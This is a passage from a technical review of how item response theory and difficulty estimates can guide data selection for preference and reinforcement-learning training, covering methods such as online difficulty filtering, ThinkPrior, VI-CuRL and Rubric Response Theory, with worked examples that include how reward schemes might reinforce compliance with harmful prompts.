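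Calculating influence is slow, so the practical method uses two faster measures: the model's DPO margin, and how much its loss on a pair exceeds that of a copy trained on the validation set. It keeps pairs in the middle range of both. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the selected 64% of the data, its win rate against its starting version on AlpacaEval was 87%, compared with 78% when trained on all the data and 61% when trained on the discarded pairs. But the margins come from a model that had already trained on the same pairs, so memorization could make some hard pairs look easier.

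Zhang and colleagues also found that models from the same family selected more of the same pairs than models from different families did. They conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. A single ranking of pairs, whether from a judge or a selection model, can't account for this difference.

| Study | Measure of difficulty or value | Pairs favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Loss of models trained on other pairs | Easiest 50–60% |
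| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward gap from an oracle | Easiest, often only 20% |
| Pang and colleagues | Gap between a language model's ratings | Large gaps for DPO, small gaps for imitation |
| Qi and colleagues | Margin of an already trained model | Hardest 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Influence on validation pairs, or cheaper substitutes | Middle range |

For DPO on a small model, the evidence favours removing the hardest pairs, but not any particular cutoff.

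### What IRT could add

Fitting IRT to many reward models might separate the different reasons for a high loss, but this is untested, as no published study appears to have done it for training pairs. *DualEval* (2026) comes close, but it uses a reward model's scores to estimate the abilities of the chat models that wrote the responses. Here, the reward models would be the test takers, as they are on a reward-model benchmark.

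The table shows four invented pairs, all with a high validation loss for the model in training.

| Pair | Weak reward models that pass | Strong reward models that pass | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | Hard for most models, but sound |
| B | 90% | 97% | Hard for this model in particular |
| C | 45% | 10% | Wrong label, or a bias that strong models share |
| D | 50% | 50% | No clear preference |

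Selective DPO could drop all four. A trainer with the IRT results might instead save pair A for a larger model, keep pair B, send pair C to a human reviewer and drop pair D. Pair C has the falling pattern that the 4PL detector uses to find wrong labels in benchmarks. Pair B may be especially useful because it could correct a weakness other models don't have, but only a training experiment could show whether it helps.

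IRT difficulty alone wouldn't identify pair B, because it measures how hard the pair is for the whole cohort. The trainer would also need the model's own result on the pair when the pair was held out of training. The sign of the DPO margin could serve as a pass or fail. The size of the margin would be harder to compare with an IRT prediction, because it depends on β and on how long the model trained.

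The six models that Gao and colleagues trained for each ranking couldn't replace a varied cohort, since all six start from the same base model and share its weaknesses. Public reward models from different developers would work better, but any that had memorized UltraFeedback's wrong labels would be marked correct on the mislabeled pairs that the IRT fit should flag.

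## Difficulty during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, whereas both responses in a preference dataset exist before training starts. A prompt that the model nearly always fails at the start may be easy by the end, so the trainer has to keep updating the estimate of how hard each prompt is for the model.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

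Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer each prompt several times and scores every attempt. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

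With a pass rate of P, the chance that G independent attempts include at least one pass and one failure is 1 − P^G − (1 − P)^G. The table gives this chance for eight attempts.

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed results | P(1 − P), as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 19% |
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under the Rasch model, an item's Fisher information is P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing. The prompts most informative to an evaluator are therefore also the most likely to produce the mix of passes and failures that GRPO needs to learn. With two attempts per prompt, the chance of mixed results is proportional to this information. With larger groups, that chance falls more slowly as the pass rate moves away from 50%, so a trainer who uses eight attempts loses little by choosing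 prompts with a pass rate of 25%.

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, show that dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with both passes and failures the same total squared advantage, whether one of eight attempts passes or four do. By this measure, a prompt's difficulty affects how often it produces a learning signal but not how strong the signal is. The measure is rough because the actual update also depends on the text of the responses.

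A model that refuses the bare pipe bomb request 98% of the time will have mixed results, and so a training signal, in only 15% of groups of eight. This does little harm because the model already refuses almost every time. But if the model always complies with a harmful request, training on that request produces no signal, even though this is the behavior that most needs fixing. The trainer would have to show the model some good responses first, or start with an easier version of the prompt.

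The prompts most likely to give mixed results also change as the model improves. Suppose one prompt has a pass rate of 5% and another 50%. Under the Rasch model, if the model's ability rises by 2.9 units, their pass rates become 50% and 95%. The first prompt now gives mixed results 99% of the time and the second only 34%, although neither prompt's difficulty, b, has changed. In principle, a trainer with fitted IRT difficulties could re-estimate only the model's ability, but this assumes that training improves the model equally on all prompts.

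### Filtering by the current pass rate

The most direct approach is to measure the pass rate during training. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had the model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. They kept a problem only if its pass rate fell between two thresholds, such as 25% and 75%, and continued sampling problems until they had a full batch of 16.

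This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with plain GRPO. It also overtook plain GRPO in fewer than half as many training steps. The step count excludes the attempts that the filter discards, but Bae and colleagues report that training time also fell.

Filtering once before training worked less well. For the smaller model, plain GRPO averaged 26.3%. A one-off filter based on the starting model's pass rates gave the same average, and one based on a larger model's pass rates gave 28.4%. Removing only the problems on which every attempt failed gave about 25%. Some of these differences could be noise, since one of the benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

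The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the results. Bae and colleagues compare the starting model with the best model that training could reach, given a penalty β for moving away from the start. They state that the KL divergence between the two is at least P(1 − P)/(2β²), which is largest when the pass rate P is 50%. But this expression is only an approximation for large β. At P = 0.5 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.120, below the stated minimum of 0.125. At β = 0.1, the divergence is largest at a pass rate of about 10%. Training on hard prompts may therefore be more useful than the theory implies, which would fit the large gains that Pikus and colleagues got from them. The practical obstacle is that a small group of attempts at a hard prompt often contains no success to learn from.

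### Setting difficulty before training starts

Some training prompts come from programs that can generate puzzles at any level of difficulty. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, used 400 such programs to train a reasoning model at the AI company Zyphra. For each program, they modelled the pass rate at difficulty level d as

P = 1 / (1 + e^((d − μ)/s))

This is a 2PL in which the language model stays the same and the difficulty varies. The midpoint μ acts as the model's ability on that kind of puzzle, and 1/s acts as the discrimination. To find μ, the researchers kept a pool of candidate curves. At each step, they picked one, favouring those that fitted the results so far, tested the model near the difficulty level where that curve predicted a 50% pass rate, and reweighted the candidates. They started training at the estimated midpoint because Fisher information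 is highest there.

During training, a simpler rule adjusted the difficulty level. The level rose by one when more than 70% of a group's attempts passed, and fell by one when they all failed. With 16 attempts per group and a true pass rate of 50%, the level rises after about 4% of groups and almost never falls, so the puzzles will tend to become somewhat harder, with a pass rate below 50%.

That drift may suit this model's training, because Washbourne and colleagues divided advantages by the group's average reward instead of by the standard deviation of its rewards. A group with one pass in 16 then has a total squared advantage of 240, compared with 16 for a group with eight passes. Under this formula, the expected signal is strongest at a pass rate well below 50%. ZAYA1-8B matched or beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks, but those scores reflect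 the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the difficulty schedule contributed.

Sha and colleagues' method, ThinkPrior, estimates the difficulty of a fixed set of prompts before the model to be trained has attempted any of them. A 3-billion-parameter model first answered each of 250 mathematics problems 16 times. ThinkPrior treats this smaller model's pass rate on each problem as if it came from four attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model in training. It selects the problems that the larger model is most likely to get right on some attempts and wrong on others, and updates its estimates as the larger model's results arrive.

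The expected chance of mixed results accounts for uncertainty about a prompt's pass rate. If a trainer knows that the rate is 50%, the chance of mixed results in eight attempts is 99%. If 50% is only an estimate from the equivalent of four attempts, the chance is 89%, because the true rate could be near 0% or 100%.

Over 16 runs, this starting information reduced the share of groups with uniform results in the first ten steps by 55%, compared with the same method without it. Final accuracy was about the same. Sha and colleagues also combined ThinkPrior with DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards uniform groups and samples replacements. The combination needed 10.6% fewer attempts per run (7,381 instead of 8,256), with equal accuracy. It also required 4,000 attempts by the smaller model. If each of these takes three-sevenths as much compute as an attempt by the larger model, the savings offset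 them after about two runs.

The study also tested difficulties from a 2PL IRT model fitted to the answers of many models, which allows a rare direct comparison with IRT. The table gives the rank correlation between each difficulty estimate and the larger model's actual pass rates.

| Source of the estimate | All 250 problems | 76 problems with useful difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL fitted to many models | 0.76 | 0.45 |
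| Smaller model's pass rate | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Length of a small model's reasoning | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The useful problems had pass rates between about 18% and 82%. IRT ranked the full set of problems better, but much of its advantage came from separating very easy problems from very hard ones, and a trainer would skip both kinds anyway. In the first ten steps, 12.5% of groups had uniform results with the 2PL estimates and 13.8% with the smaller model's pass rates, a small difference given that each figure is an average of only three runs.

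ThinkPrior can also miss useful prompts. It ranked 21 of the 76 useful problems near the bottom because the smaller model passed all or none of its attempts on them. The method collects no new evidence on a problem until it selects that problem. In safety training, it could therefore miss a prompt that the model used to refuse reliably but has started to comply with, so the trainer should occasionally retest some unselected prompts.

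### Confidence without a grader

All of these methods need a grader. *VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) instead selects prompts by the model's confidence, calculated from its average token entropy over several attempts. Training starts with roughly the fifth of each batch on which the model is most confident and gradually expands to include every prompt. The method doesn't reduce the number of attempts, because the model must answer every prompt before the trainer can rank them.

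The reward can also be computed without a grader. In one setting, an attempt earned a reward if its answer matched the majority of the model's answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Majority-vote reward with VI-CuRL | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 0.1% | 34.2% | 31.6% |
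| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 41.2% | 58.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12.6% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.8% | 43.4% | 41.1% |

VI-CuRL helped most where training with the majority-vote reward alone made the model worse. On the other two models, it added less than two points. Oddly, with VI-CuRL, the DeepSeek model scored higher when trained on majority votes than on correct answers (58.6% against 55.7%), so something besides the order of the prompts probably affects these scores.

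Cai and Sugiyama argue that VI-CuRL works because updates from confident prompts vary less. When they kept about a fifth of the prompts, the variance of the updates was 20% to 45% lower than when they used all of them. VI-CuRL probably doesn't work by measuring difficulty well, since token entropy was among the weakest predictors of other models' failures in the comparison by Bao and colleagues.

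A steadier update can still go in the wrong direction. If a model complies with a harmful prompt on six of eight attempts, rewarding the majority answer reinforces compliance, and ordering prompts by confidence may put that prompt first. Cai and Sugiyama ran their tests on mathematics and general knowledge, where a confident model is more likely to be right.

### Rubric criteria as items

Many responses, such as medical advice, have no single correct answer, so a trainer can have a judge model check each response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the maximum daily dose". Uniform rewards are a problem here too. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a requirement to a prompt whenever another model can't tell which of two responses from the trained model is better. This raised the average score on instruction-following benchmarks from 50.5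 with fixed prompts to 52.0.

A different remedy is to get more information from the rubric. The usual reward is the share of available points that a response earns, so responses that meet different criteria can tie. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as an item and each response as a respondent. The trait is the response's quality, z, and the chance of meeting a criterion is

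P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), repeats four steps during training:

1. An embedding model converts the prompt and each criterion into numbers, and a small network uses them to predict the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. The researchers first train this network on verdicts they have already collected, and it can then handle criteria it has never seen.
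2. The model writes eight responses, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.
3. RRT finds the most probable quality of each response, given its verdicts and a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. GRPO uses this quality as the reward.
4. RRT holds these qualities fixed and adjusts the network slightly, so that its predictions fit the new verdicts better. The predicted difficulties can therefore fall as the model improves.

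Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each, both with a discrimination of 1. Two responses each meet one criterion, so they tie on points. The table shows their rewards under RRT.

| Difficulties of the two criteria | Meets only the easier one | Meets only the harder one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| −2 and 0 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

Surprising verdicts have the most influence on a response's estimated quality. A response of average quality would meet a criterion with a difficulty of 2 only 2% of the time, so meeting it is strong evidence of high quality. It would fail a criterion with a difficulty of −2 just as rarely, so failing it is strong evidence of low quality. This is why the response that meets the harder criterion wins in the first row and loses in the second.

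This result requires the normal curve. Under a logistic 2PL, the ranking depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria a response meets, so these responses would still tie.

GRPO then magnifies the difference. If these were the only two responses in a group, rewards of 0.62 and 0.43 would produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Breaking a tie therefore helps only if RRT has correctly judged which response is better. RRT breaks few ties. In groups of eight, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% with points to 3.6% with RRT on medical prompts, and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. Most of RRT's effect must come from changing the rewards of responses that were not tied.

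RRT can also reduce the amount of judging by choosing which criteria to check. It sums each unjudged criterion's Fisher information over the eight responses, sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge, updates the quality estimates and repeats until the judging budget runs out.

### What the rubric experiments found

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts and measured the share of criteria that its responses met. The average share was 71.0% before training, 73.4% after GRPO with points and 75.1% after GRPO with RRT. The network's updates during training accounted for 0.5 of the 1.7 percentage points by which GRPO with RRT exceeded GRPO with points.

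The improvement was larger on criteria that the untrained model often failed. The researchers divided the medical criteria and the science criteria into four difficulty levels each. RRT beat GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight groups, including all the medium, hard and very hard ones. RRT's responses were shorter, so the gain didn't come from writing more.

The result did not carry over to other models. RRT scored 0.2 points lower than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. Repeating the Qwen3.5-4B comparison several times would show how much of the 1.7-point difference is due to chance.

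With half the judging budget and no updates to the network, RRT came within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging. On the medical and science prompts, this cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by about a quarter. Choosing informative criteria explains only a small part of the result, since RRT with a random half of the criteria reached about 73.0%.

GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning what GPT-5.5 accepts. Repeated verdicts on the same response agreed about 95% of the time, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is accurate.

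RRT also assumes that one quality explains all the verdicts on a response. Yazdani and colleagues found that the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between criteria, but this dependence was weak. The average correlation between two criteria in the same rubric was 0.04 on the medical prompts and 0.09 to 0.12 on the others, so knowing whether a response meets one criterion does little to help predict whether it meets another.

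A prediction test supports the same conclusion. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the response's other verdicts. For ranking responses on the same criterion, RRT and a plain average of the other verdicts both had an AUROC of 0.66. When the comparison also included different criteria, RRT had an AUROC of 0.80 and the average had 0.69, because RRT could predict which criteria were hard.

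### Rubrics that mix helpfulness and harmlessness

RRT assumes that each response has a single quality, and that the chance of meeting each criterion rises with it. This assumption is most doubtful when a rubric rewards both helpful detail and the absence of dangerous detail. If more detailed responses also tend to be more dangerous, no single score can rise with the chance of meeting both kinds of criteria, just as one "safety" trait can't describe both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

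Suppose a question about drug doses has four helpfulness criteria worth one point each and one harmlessness criterion worth four points. The verdicts on the helpfulness criteria tend to agree, so the fitted quality mostly measures helpfulness. The harmlessness criterion should then have a negative discrimination, but the network can produce only positive ones, so it would probably output a low value. The table assumes a discrimination of 0.3 for harmlessness, 1 for the other criteria, and a difficulty of 0 for all five.

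| Response | Helpfulness criteria met | Harmless | Reward from points | Reward from RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | No | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| B | 3 of 4 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The rubric's author gave harmlessness half of all the points, and a reward based on points clearly favours response B. RRT favours the harmful response, partly because of the low discrimination and partly because RRT doesn't use the points. Even if all five criteria had a discrimination of 1, the two responses would tie under RRT.

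A limited judging budget would make this worse. The harmlessness criterion has a discrimination of 0.3, so it provides at most 9% of the peak information of the others, and RRT would check it last. At half the budget, the judge might never check whether the response was dangerous.

This example is constructed, and Yazdani and colleagues did not test rubrics like it. They suggest that several quality scores could handle rubrics with explicit trade-offs. A developer could also keep harmlessness out of the quality score, check it on every response regardless of budget, and give a low reward to any response that fails. To find out whether a rubric needs this treatment, the developer could collect verdicts before training and look for criteria that correlate negatively with the rest, as auditors do to find faulty benchmark items.
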